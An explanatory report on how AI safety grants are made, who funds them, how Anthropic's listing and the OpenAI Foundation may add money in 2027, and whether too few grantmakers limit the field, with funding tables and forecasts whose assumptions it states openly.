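# AI safety grantmaking as funding grows: can trusted evaluators keep up, and what are the alternatives?

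## How AI safety grants are made, and by whom

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. AI companies and governments pay for some of it, but much of the rest depends on gifts, because the benefits go to the public and few customers would pay for them. The independent research lab FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its backers for 2025 included two large philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, and at least three smaller sources.

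Grantmakers decide where such money goes. They find, investigate and recommend grants, usually with somebody else's money. "Evaluator" is a broader term that also includes the volunteers and part-time judges who assess projects for a funder alongside other jobs.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. It also advises other donors, and directed over $200 million for them across all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as it stood on 1 November 2026. Manifund is itself a small funder and runs a website where donors publicly fund projects.

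| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 | Its own upper limit, for all its causes |
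| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 12 | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | 10 | Main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | 1 | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | almost $0 | $11M | 1 | Projected from ten months |
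| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | 2 | Estimated from a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2 | Projected from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 1 | Money left by its predecessor |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, against roughly $570 million for 2025. Both totals include some double counting because funders also give through one another. New fortunes at AI companies could add much more funding. The 2025 figure for Coefficient is probably too low, because Manifund took it from a public database that leaves out some grants. The database shows $324 million for Coefficient's main AI fund in 2025, while Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for technical safety, security and training alone. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the company OpenAI, had published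 no list of its AI grants by November, so its $250 million is the least certain of the large figures in the table.

The staff counts can also overstate the number of grantmakers, because they include a share of the people who work on operations and communications. Of the 75 people counted for Coefficient, 43 work on AI grant teams. Manifund estimated 18 for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, by halving Longview's total staff count, while *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a fundraising post for a Longview fund, counted six AI grantmakers going into 2026. The table leaves out the part-time evaluators that SFF and Lightcone Commons rely on, twelve at SFF in 2026 and fifteen at Lightcone Commons. Both combine their evaluators' valuations through a procedure known as the S-process. SFF distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and, since 2026, from Moskovitz.

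### One proposal, from first reading to renewal

In passive grantmaking, a funder assesses the proposals that applicants send in. Many come in response to a request for proposals, a published call that describes the work a funder wants to support. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had a deadline in January 2026, invited short expressions of interest from individuals and organisations anywhere in the world.

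When a four-person research group asks for two years of salaries and computing time, an investigator first reads the proposal to decide whether it deserves more attention. In 2016, Open Philanthropy listed what the investigator should find out at this stage: what is special about the grant, what the group could do with different amounts of money, when it needs an answer, who else might fund it, what success would look like and what could go wrong. At Coefficient Giving today, the investigator then sends a short write-up to a manager or other senior colleague. According to Coefficient's *Grantmaking Process*, this early check keeps applicants from preparing detailed material for a grant that has little chance. Proposals from an open call and renewals of about the same size may skip it.

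On a first reading, a grantmaker also compares the proposal with everything else the money could fund. The funding bar is the lowest expected benefit per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), an informal essay on the work, gives an example in which the bar is one unit of value per dollar. A $1 million project expected to yield 10 million units clears that bar by 9 million units. The funder would turn down a $1 million project expected to yield 800,000 units, even though it would do some good.

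Room for more funding is the additional money an organisation could use well now. A good record on past grants does not establish how much that is. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund, gives the example in *Our grantmaking process* of a researcher who does good work on $100,000 but might not be able to use millions productively. Assessments of room for more funding also go out of date. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance and policy team, explained in the discussion under his *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a group may find new uses for money soon after a grant, when his staff do not have the capacity to reassess it.

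If the senior colleague agrees, the investigator starts a full investigation and questions the group about its plan, the reasons to think it would matter, the obstacles and the people. Coefficient Giving estimates that a typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, and that a complex or multi-year one lasts four to six months. This is a lot of time for a small organisation, particularly if it is turned down. Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy* said that some teams could pay rejected applicants who had been asked for a lot of their time, with up to $2,500 for the first two to ten hours and up to $250 for each hour after that.

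Funders publish less about their own hours, but a rough estimate is possible for the Long-Term Future Fund, which made mostly small grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* (2023), a question session with the fund's managers, one participant put the workload at about 250 grants a year on about 1.5 full-time staff. At 2,000 working hours a year per person, that is 12 hours for each grant made. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, counted 878 applications and 263 grants in the year to March 2023. Averaged over all applications, staff time was about three and a half hours each, including calls and paperwork. The participant in the question session also guessed that one Open Philanthropy team made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight people, which is about 40 hours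 per grant at the same working hours.

With so little time, grantmakers rely heavily on references. A former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, commenting on Bergal's essay, said that managers relied heavily on personal networks and on other people's impressions of an applicant, so people they already knew were much more likely to get money. Asking around also turns up information that isn't in any proposal. A former colleague may report that a founder treats staff badly, or another funder may explain why it stopped funding the organisation. In the question session, Zhang mentioned hesitating over organisations whose leaders seemed more dangerous than most to the people around them. The investigator often can't share such information outside the funder, sometimes not even with the applicant.

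By this stage the proposal has often changed. The investigator asks what the group would do with a smaller or larger grant, and may suggest dropping one strand of work or adding the salary for a post the group had not thought of. A funder can make such changes conditions of the grant, but a plainly stated opinion can be enough because, as *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* points out, projects try to make their funders happy. Some terms are fixed, such as Coefficient Giving's limit on overheads, which its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* sets at 10% of direct costs for universities and typically 15% for other organisations.

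An investor in a failed company loses only the stake, but a bad AI safety grant can leave the world worse off than no grant. Projects expected to do more harm than good are called net-negative. The ARM Fund watches in particular for work that might speed up AI progress, and for work that could make people complacent by making a dangerous system look safe. Investigators disagree about such cases. Manifund reports that in 2026 SFF asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was in dispute.

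The investigator now writes the recommendation. At Coefficient this is a longer version of the first write-up, addressed to a manager and senior leaders. The discussion that follows usually takes one to two weeks and requires nothing more from the applicant. The number of approvers has fallen. In 2016 both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, had to agree to every grant. Coefficient Giving says that by September 2026 a typical grant needed active sign-off from one person besides the investigator. The ARM Fund says its managers vote instead. One manager investigates the application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may read the assessment and add their own scores. The fund makes the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

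After approving a grant, Coefficient Giving generally recommends it to another body, often one that houses a donor-advised fund. This is a charitable account that lets donors take a tax deduction when they pay money in and recommend grants later. The charity that houses the account has the final legal say, so it carries out its own checks. Coefficient reports that over 99.5% of the grants it has conditionally approved were eventually paid, but the checks take time. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and for individuals, 40 days for nonprofits elsewhere, 50 days for American universities and 76 days for foreign ones. The four-person group wants a multi-year grant, so even if it is an American nonprofit, the published figures add up to roughly five to seven months from the start of the investigation to payment.

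After making a grant, the investigator checks in, commonly every six months, by phone or with a short form. Formal reports exist mainly for legal reasons. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which houses one of Coefficient Giving's donor-advised funds, requires them, but Coefficient tells grantees to spend as little time on them as possible because its own staff typically never see them. When the grant nears its end, the investigator opens a renewal, which considers the same questions but gives more weight to what the group has done since the first investigation. A renewal can be faster than the first investigation and involve far more money. Coefficient Giving recently renewed its support for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given in the previous four years.

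### Active grantmaking

Funders don't receive proposals for all the work they want done. In active grantmaking, a funder decides what is missing, then finds or recruits people to build it. Muehlhauser's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) divides this into defining a project that would fill an important gap, finding a suitable founder, and persuading them to take the money and start.

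To find a gap, a grantmaker needs to know which dangers across the field matter most and who already works on them. Muehlhauser's examples of gaps include software that would help an AI company notice and block the theft of its models, technology for checking that countries keep to an AI treaty, and policy work in countries that funders have neglected. Comparing AI with other industries can also reveal gaps. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders, argues that until recently AI had nothing comparable to incident investigators in aviation, trial regulators in medicine or independent auditors in finance.

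The grantmaker next outlines an organisation's purpose, first projects, staffing needs and budget, then looks for someone to run it. Good candidates usually have good jobs, and many have never thought of founding anything. Coefficient has advertised for recruiters to work solely on helping its grantmakers find founders, with $5,000 for a successful referral. Muehlhauser says much of Coefficient's success so far has come from people outside its staff's immediate networks. A founder who agrees will also want to change the plan, and Muehlhauser expects the project to change to fit that person's strengths and views. Project Tailwind conducts part of the search publicly by inviting potential founders to come forward. Manifund gives Tailwind's funding range as $200,000 to $2 million for the earliest stage, rising to $200 million or more for organisations ready to grow.

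Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. An applicant arrives with a plan, a team and a budget, and has already done much of the work. In active grantmaking the funder's staff do that work, and a good part of it produces no grant, because a gap turns out to be less important than it looked or every suitable founder declines. The first grant may also be small. Epoch's renewal, by contrast, was 34 times the largest grant in Project Tailwind's earliest stage, and an investigator could assess it against years of past results. Coefficient closed its AI governance call to free staff for active work, which suggests the difference in effort is large, though nobody seems to have published a ratio.

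Grants to new organisations can be quick or large. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety. It also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Both founders were already well known, however, and the 12 days do not include any thinking done before that conversation. Muehlhauser regards the earlier attempts at active grantmaking as a great success, but his posts do not give the number of attempts or failures, so outsiders cannot work out how much the extra staff time achieves.

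### What it means to trust an evaluator

Funders and donors often say they need evaluators they can trust. Trust is partly about honesty, but in practice it is the extent to which an approver will act on an investigator's conclusion without repeating the work.

Open Philanthropy once had a rule for how far its leaders would trust programme officers' judgement. From 2017, Karnofsky and Tuna had to understand and support the case for at least half of each officer's grantmaking. Up to another 40% could go to grants they took largely on trust, provided they could easily imagine supporting them if they knew more. The last 10% was at the officer's discretion, subject to basic checks that a grant would not create risks for the organisation. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if many people must understand a decision, it will favour evidence that is easy to verify and miss good long-term bets. It also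 expected that trusting investigators more would reduce the amount of investigation needed.

Misplacing this kind of trust could waste a lot of money. Muehlhauser expects a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Some of the people hired for this role came straight from university.

Managers with little time find it hard to check evaluators' work. Bergal, the fund's chair, said that when a less experienced evaluator gave her a summary of an applicant, she could not tell whether it left out a crucial fact, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself. She estimated that the time she spent on each application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its evaluator had been with the fund. Evaluators she did not yet trust therefore saved her little time, and she was already the fund's bottleneck.

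Grantmakers are slow to learn whether their grants worked. When a company sells something people want, its founders and investors can see revenue rise. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Project Tailwind warns founders that a nonprofit has no such signal, and that experts in this field disagree about fundamentals. Grantmakers who choose among founders face the same problems, and may commit several years' budgets before anyone can tell whether the first year's choices were good.

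Private information makes outside checks harder still. A grantmaker who rejects a project because of a confidential report cannot publish the reason. Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) warns donors that if a project has circulated for a while without funding, there is a fair chance that other funders have already rejected it, sometimes for reasons they cannot share. But the project may also have gone unfunded only because nobody had time to read the proposal, and outsiders cannot tell which happened.

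Much of that information reaches grantmakers through friends and former colleagues. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants, and that these ties create conflicts of interest as well as giving staff useful context. Excluding everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who know the applicants best.

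A donor who gives through a fund also has to trust the fund's managers to have judged their own investigators correctly. Some funds give larger donors more information. Longview opens its private funds to people who give more than $100,000 and sends reports on the funds to those donors instead of publishing them, so that the funds can support confidential or riskier projects.

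## Estimating how much money will arrive, and when

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after funders had set most of their 2026 budgets. The listing put a market price on the shares that the founders, the employees and the company have promised to charity. At that price, those shares are worth more than a hundred times what AI safety receives in a year. But a promised share becomes an AI safety grant only if its owner is free to transfer it, does so, recommends a grant from the proceeds, and chooses AI safety over other causes.

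### What Anthropic's founders, staff and company have promised

The largest pledge is from the seven co-founders, who say they will give away 80% of their equity. KSL valued this at $112 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, which implies about 1.35 billion pledged shares. Mint's *IPO* lists about 240 million shares for each of six founders, which fits that figure. The pledge isn't legally binding.

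Employees can also pledge shares, which Anthropic must match with shares of its own, but only once the employee donates. About half of employees take part, according to the Associated Press (2026). Anthropic gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each donated by newer staff. In its S-1, the document a company files before listing, it set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch put the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the match at about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. That is an average match of 2.3 to one, so most of the pledged value probably comes from staff on the three-to-one rate.

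The Public Benefit Fund, a company wholly owned by Anthropic, holds 5% of Anthropic's shares, or nearly 850 million. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported that none of the fund's equity may go to lobbying or political giving, which rules out some AI policy work. The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted that Anthropic gave no timetable for paying money out when it announced the fund in October.

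TechCrunch's total of about $156 billion combines the fund, the employees' pledges and the match, valued at roughly $95 a share. It leaves out the founders, who would add $128 billion at that price, as well as later employee pledges and any further shares for the fund. But half of the total is the fund, which has not promised any money to AI safety. The table shows the value of all four promises at the lowest price since listing, the offering price and the closing price on 4 December.

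| Promise | Shares | At $73.85 | At $83 | At $126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1.35 billion | $100B | $112B | $170B |
| Employees' pledges | 0.24 billion | $18B | $20B | $30B |
| Company match | 0.55 billion | $41B | $46B | $69B |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | $63B | $71B | $107B |
| Total | 3 billion | about $220B | about $250B | about $375B |

### From a pledge to a grant

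The share price is the first source of uncertainty. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that Anthropic's stock reached $115.10 on its first day and fell to $73.85 six days later. The German market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) shows that it had closed at $126 by 4 December. In nine days, the four promises together gained about $155 billion in value, with no new shares promised. The close was just above $124.50, the first level at which the board may enlarge the Public Benefit Fund. Another 2% would be worth about $43 billion, but the board doesn't have to add it.

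A fall in the share price is just as easy to imagine. Only about 7% of the company's shares were sold in the offering, and many more will come onto the market over the next year. If employees, investors and charities all sell at once, they will get less than the current price.

Most of the promised shares can't be sold or donated yet because of a lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling for a set time after a listing. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first results. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, often by 60 days. KSL reported that many employees can neither sell nor donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. An earlier *Anthropic Aktie* report on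 the whole schedule put the largest release, about 3 billion shares, after the first-quarter results or on 17 May 2027, whichever comes first.

The founders have to wait longer because their lock-up can last 365 days, but Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes an exception that lets them transfer up to 29% of their holdings from the time of that large May release. This would cover a little over a third of their pledge, or about $62 billion at $126 a share. Funds should therefore expect almost nothing from the founders' pledge in early 2027, but could expect a great deal in 2028.

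Even a completed donation may not reach a working charity for years. Anthropic works with companies that run donor-advised funds, and American law sets no deadline for making grants from these funds. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, estimates in *"Charitable Giving" Isn't What You Think* that selling $10 million of stock could easily bring a tax bill of more than $3.5 million. An employee facing such a bill has a strong reason to put shares into a donor-advised fund in the year they sell, but no tax reason to grant the money quickly.

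How much of the money will go to AI safety is even harder to estimate. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that staff money would probably go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Effective altruists also give heavily to global health, poverty and animal welfare. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo reported that animal charities expect a share too. Within AI safety, critics expect AI company staff to avoid funding groups that oppose their employer. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the pledges by cause.

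### The OpenAI Foundation

Estimates of the OpenAI Foundation's giving need the same discounts, although its money is in one institution rather than thousands of private accounts. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. When OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, the stake was about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion.

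The foundation has committed $25 billion of this, with no end date, to health research and what it calls AI resilience. For 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion, 4% of the commitment. AI resilience is a wider category than AI safety, and most of the money could go to health. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 would be a quarter of the minimum pledge. The foundation's early giving is little help in checking that guess, because the first $50 million programme Taylor announced was for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity.

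### Three cases for 2027

The table below estimates how much these promises will add to AI safety grants in 2027, the first full year after the listing. Each line marked "assumed" is a judgement, and readers who disagree can substitute their own figure and redo the multiplication.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic share price (assumed) | $63 | $126 | $189 |
| Employees' pledges and match at that price | $50B | $100B | $150B |
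| Part of these donated in 2027 (assumed) | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Founders' pledge at that price | $85B | $170B | $255B |
| Part of this donated in 2027 (assumed) | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Part of the donated money granted in 2027 (assumed) | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Part of those grants for AI safety (assumed) | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| **AI safety grants from Anthropic shares** | **$0.1B** | **$1.8B** | **$9.1B** |
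| OpenAI Foundation grants, all causes (assumed) | $1B | $2.5B | $5B |
| Part of those for AI safety (assumed) | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| **AI safety grants from the OpenAI Foundation** | **$0.1B** | **$0.6B** | **$2B** |
| **Total** | **$0.2B** | **$2.4B** | **$11.1B** |

The middle case uses the closing share price on 4 December, the low case halves it, and the high case raises it by half. The donation rates are low because most shares stay locked until spring and some shareholders will wait for a better price. The grant rates are low because much of the money will enter donor-advised funds in the second half of the year, and the donors will still be deciding what to support. For the OpenAI Foundation, the low case repeats the 2026 minimum, the middle case spreads the $25 billion over ten years, and the high case spreads it over five.

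All three cases leave out the Public Benefit Fund. Each 1% of the fund would be worth about $1.1 billion at the December price, so if Anthropic decided to spend it on safety, that single decision could add more than half as much money as is expected from thousands of employees in the middle case.

The high total is more than fifty times the low one, mainly because the high case sets every assumption high and the low case sets every assumption low. The forecast depends most on how donors split their money between causes. In the middle case, raising AI safety's share of the Anthropic grants from 10% to 40%, with nothing else changed, increases the AI safety funding from those grants from $0.7 billion to $2.9 billion. A careful survey of what the largest pledgers intend would therefore improve the forecast more than better guesses about the stock.

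Adding these totals to the $1.85 billion that funders expected to give in 2026 would count some money twice. That sum already includes Manifund's $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation. Some Anthropic employees will also give through existing funders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Coefficient Giving, Longview and Astralis among the likely recipients. If the other funders repeated their 2026 giving and none of the new money passed through them, the middle case would bring the 2027 total to about $4 billion.

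A widely shared estimate by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, is much larger, but it covers every cause. In May 2026 Ransohoff calculated that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year, and perhaps $100 billion, to intended giving in the United States. Americans gave roughly $590 billion to charity in 2024, so the lower figure would increase that by about 6%. Reich repeated the estimate and listed some of the commitments behind it, including about $90 billion from Anthropic's founders and $60 billion connected with the company's matching programme. Together, those two sums would last about four years at $37 billion a year.

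The estimate therefore depends on valuations holding up, donors keeping their word, and either fast giving or large sums from other companies. It is also an estimate of intended giving, which a donor can fulfil by putting money into a donor-advised fund. The middle case above puts actual grants to all causes at about $10 billion in 2027, roughly a quarter of Ransohoff's lower figure. Not all the money Ransohoff describes as aimed at AI would go to safety. DT Next's *Charitable Wealth* reports that Ransohoff expects it to focus on the "AI transition", including questions about meaning and what makes a life good.

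### When promised money disappeared

AI safety organisations have already lost one large source of promised funding. In February 2022 the FTX Foundation, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the Future Fund. It planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, some of it through independent regrantors, and by September it had committed about $160 million. In November customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX couldn't repay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud.

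Organisations that had hired people in expectation of a promised Future Fund grant suddenly had to pay salaries without it. The people running FTX's bankruptcy also tried to recover money that organisations had already received, so that it could go to FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed many effective altruist projects, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

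Charities are much less likely to have to return donations with Anthropic. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project for detecting new pathogens, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares even if the whole AI industry collapsed. But promised gifts could still lose value before they arrive. Anthropic's stock fell 36% from its peak on the first day to its low the following week, so an employee who had promised a charity $1 million in shares at the peak would have had $640,000 to give at the low.

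AI safety funding is also becoming more dependent on the AI industry. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and, with Tuna, has moved that stake into a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock. A crash in AI shares would reduce the wealth of several major funders at once, so having grants from all of them would protect an organisation less than it seemed to. A funder can reduce this risk by selling shares as soon as it is allowed to and promising grants only from the cash. A grantee can hold a reserve and avoid hiring until pledged money arrives.

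### Spending quickly or waiting

Kaufman has also argued that donors who expect much more money to arrive next year should give more now. One way to estimate the benefit is to assume that each doubling of the field's yearly funding does the same amount of good, so an extra dollar does half as much good when total funding is twice as large. If AI safety receives $1.85 billion in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027, as in the middle case, a dollar granted in 2026 does about 2.2 times as much good as one granted in 2027. In the high case the ratio is almost seven. In the low case funding hardly changes, so giving earlier has no advantage.

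This reasoning applies best to a donor who is small compared with the field. Someone with $1 billion would change the yearly totals, so they would do better to spread the money until an extra dollar did about the same amount of good in each year. Early money also does the most good when it prepares organisations to use later funding. GiveDirectly, for example, secured investment this year to build a supply chain for mobile phones, because the people it helps need a phone to receive a transfer. An AI safety group might hire a finance director or train research managers before it takes on thirty new staff.

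AI progress is another reason to make grants quickly. If dangerous systems arrive within a few years, grants made afterwards will do little good, and a new organisation has to wait months for a funder to investigate and pay it before it can start hiring. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July that the funder might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster in response to these trends.

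The best argument for waiting comes from the same stock. According to the earlier *Anthropic Aktie* report, investors paid $25.91 a share at the start of 2026, so by 4 December a donor who had held on had nearly five times as much to give, well above the 2.2 times in the middle case. But nobody could have counted on that rise, and a donor who waits for another is making a concentrated bet on one company. The bet could help AI safety, because Anthropic's shares will probably do well if AI advances quickly, which is when the field may need more money. The gains will be of little help, though, if they arrive too late to be used.

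Donors may also choose better with more time. The essay *i need you to understand that moving fast and breaking*, by someone who joined the effective altruism community during the FTX collapse, warns that the community is again adopting Silicon Valley's habits of speed. Donors who give through a donor-advised fund can easily wait, because they have already secured the tax deduction, but they can just as easily never decide. In the Associated Press story that KSL carried, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, said that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

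For most new donors, each of the two cases applies to a different part of their fortune. They can sell shares as the lock-up allows, which protects the gift from a crash, and grant some of the cash immediately to organisations that need to grow before the larger sums arrive. They can keep the rest for projects nobody has started yet and publish a date by which they will have spent it.

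## Testing whether grantmakers are the scarce resource

In the middle case, grantmakers will have to decide where to give about $4 billion for AI safety in 2027. In spring 2026, two people with grantmaking experience at Coefficient Giving argued that there were far too few grantmakers in the field. Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient's AI governance team, estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the evidence on hiring in the field, uses the same figure. Muehlhauser, who leads the team, followed in May with *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

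Hazell recalled that proposals that plausibly cleared Coefficient's bar regularly waited too long or failed outright, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Ideas for new organisations went unexplored for the same reason. According to Muehlhauser, suitable grantmakers are so scarce that when one turns down an offer, the post often stays empty, and the millions that person would have directed usually sit in an account for another year. Hazell also expected that having more grantmakers would attract more money, because donors give more readily when someone can find and vet projects for them.

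The argument contains two easily confused claims, that a funder short of staff misses good grants and that it spends less money. The evidence for the first is much better.

### Counting the grantmakers

Hazell's estimate of 30 to 60 full-time equivalents was low-confidence and took 20 minutes. Adding programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles raised it to between 70 and 90. By November, the thirteen funders listed earlier had about 140 staff working on AI safety.

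Most of the difference comes from definitions. By the narrower counts given earlier, Coefficient and Longview have 49 grant staff. If the other eleven funders have the same proportion of grant staff as Coefficient, their 47 people include about 27. That makes 76, which is within Hazell's wider range. Hazell also guessed, from personal experience, that Coefficient grantmakers spent a third of their time on other things, such as hiring and advising grantees. Two thirds of 76 is about 51 full-time equivalents, which is within the narrower range. Some of the 76 will have started after Hazell made the estimate in March, so the match is slightly less close than it looks, but the two counts don't contradict each other.

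### The team that tripled

The strongest evidence for hiring more grantmakers comes from Coefficient's technical AI safety team. Mendel (2025), who worked on the team, reports in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that it made $40 million of grants in 2024 and was going to make over $140 million in 2025. Its headcount tripled over roughly the same period. Mendel wrote that team members thought the spread of impact per dollar had stayed about the same, so they believed they had tripled their excellent grants along with their borderline ones.

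If the field had run out of good projects at $40 million, the new staff would have had to fund worse ones or leave money unspent. The team judged that they did neither. Coefficient Giving's other grants in the area also grew more slowly than the technical team's grants. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. If those totals include all of the technical team's grants, the other grants rose by two thirds, from $128 million to about $211 million, while the technical team, which tripled in size, gave three and a half times as much.

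This doesn't show that the extra staff caused the extra grants. Coefficient's leaders may have hired where they already saw the most to fund, or decided to spend more and then hired people to do it.

A colleague of Mendel's described how one hire could make a difference. Mendel knew more about two research areas, theory and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), and wrote better descriptions of them for the team's request for proposals. Better proposals came in, and Mendel could assess them faster and defend them with more confidence. The colleague thought that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in those areas.

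Mendel gives the example of Jason Gross, a researcher who asked for $10,000 of computing time for an experiment. Instead of only deciding whether to approve that request, Mendel encouraged Gross to plan something larger, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal. The two later founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving that software behaves as intended. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

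The claim about quality is harder to rely on than the claim about volume. The team was judging grants it had chosen itself, and many were less than a year old. The post was also a job advertisement, and Mendel gave no scores or method. The self-assessment can show that the team did not feel it was lowering its standards as it grew, but not whether those standards pick out good projects. The experience of a team with three grant investigators is also little guide to going from 40 to 120.

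### Three ways to move more money

A simple formula separates the number of people from the other things that determine how much a funder gives:

dollars moved = evaluators × grants per evaluator × average grant

Coefficient's public database listed 226 AI safety grants for 2025, worth about $400 million, or about $1.8 million each on average. At that average size, granting $1 billion would take about 565 grants. With the same staff, each person would have to handle two and a half times as many grants and would have 60% less time for each. The table compares this with other ways of reaching $1 billion.

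| | Staff, compared with 2025 | Grants | Average grant | Time per grant, compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 226 | $1.8M | 100% |
| Same staff, more grants | 1 | 565 | $1.8M | 40% |
| More staff | 2.5 times | 565 | $1.8M | 100% |
| Larger grants | 1 | 226 | $4.4M | 100% |
| Some of each | 1.36 times | 307 | $3.3M | 100% |

The last row uses a realistic rate of hiring. Hazell estimated from archived staff lists that Coefficient's programme staff on global catastrophic risks, which include biosecurity as well as AI, grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26% to 36% a year. The staff had doubled between 2019 and 2022. Smaller teams can grow faster for a while. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. The review's guess is that growing much faster than this would reduce quality,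 though neither funder has said so.

Coefficient's funding has grown much faster than its staff. The portfolio that received $168 million in 2024 was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, six times as much. At the earlier rate of hiring, staff would have grown by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 over those two years, so each person would be responsible for more than three times as much money. This comparison is rough because the staff and funding figures cover different programmes and mostly different years.

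Grants missing from the database could also change these figures. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. If $500 million of that went to AI safety, that amount would have to double to reach $1 billion, rather than increase by a factor of two and a half. The average grant could be higher or lower than $1.8 million, depending on which grants are missing.

Coefficient Giving has relied heavily on larger grants. Of all the catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million it has made since it was founded, most came in 2026. Three recent AI grants, to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, total about $298 million. At the 2025 average grant size, giving out that much would have taken about 168 grants. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025.

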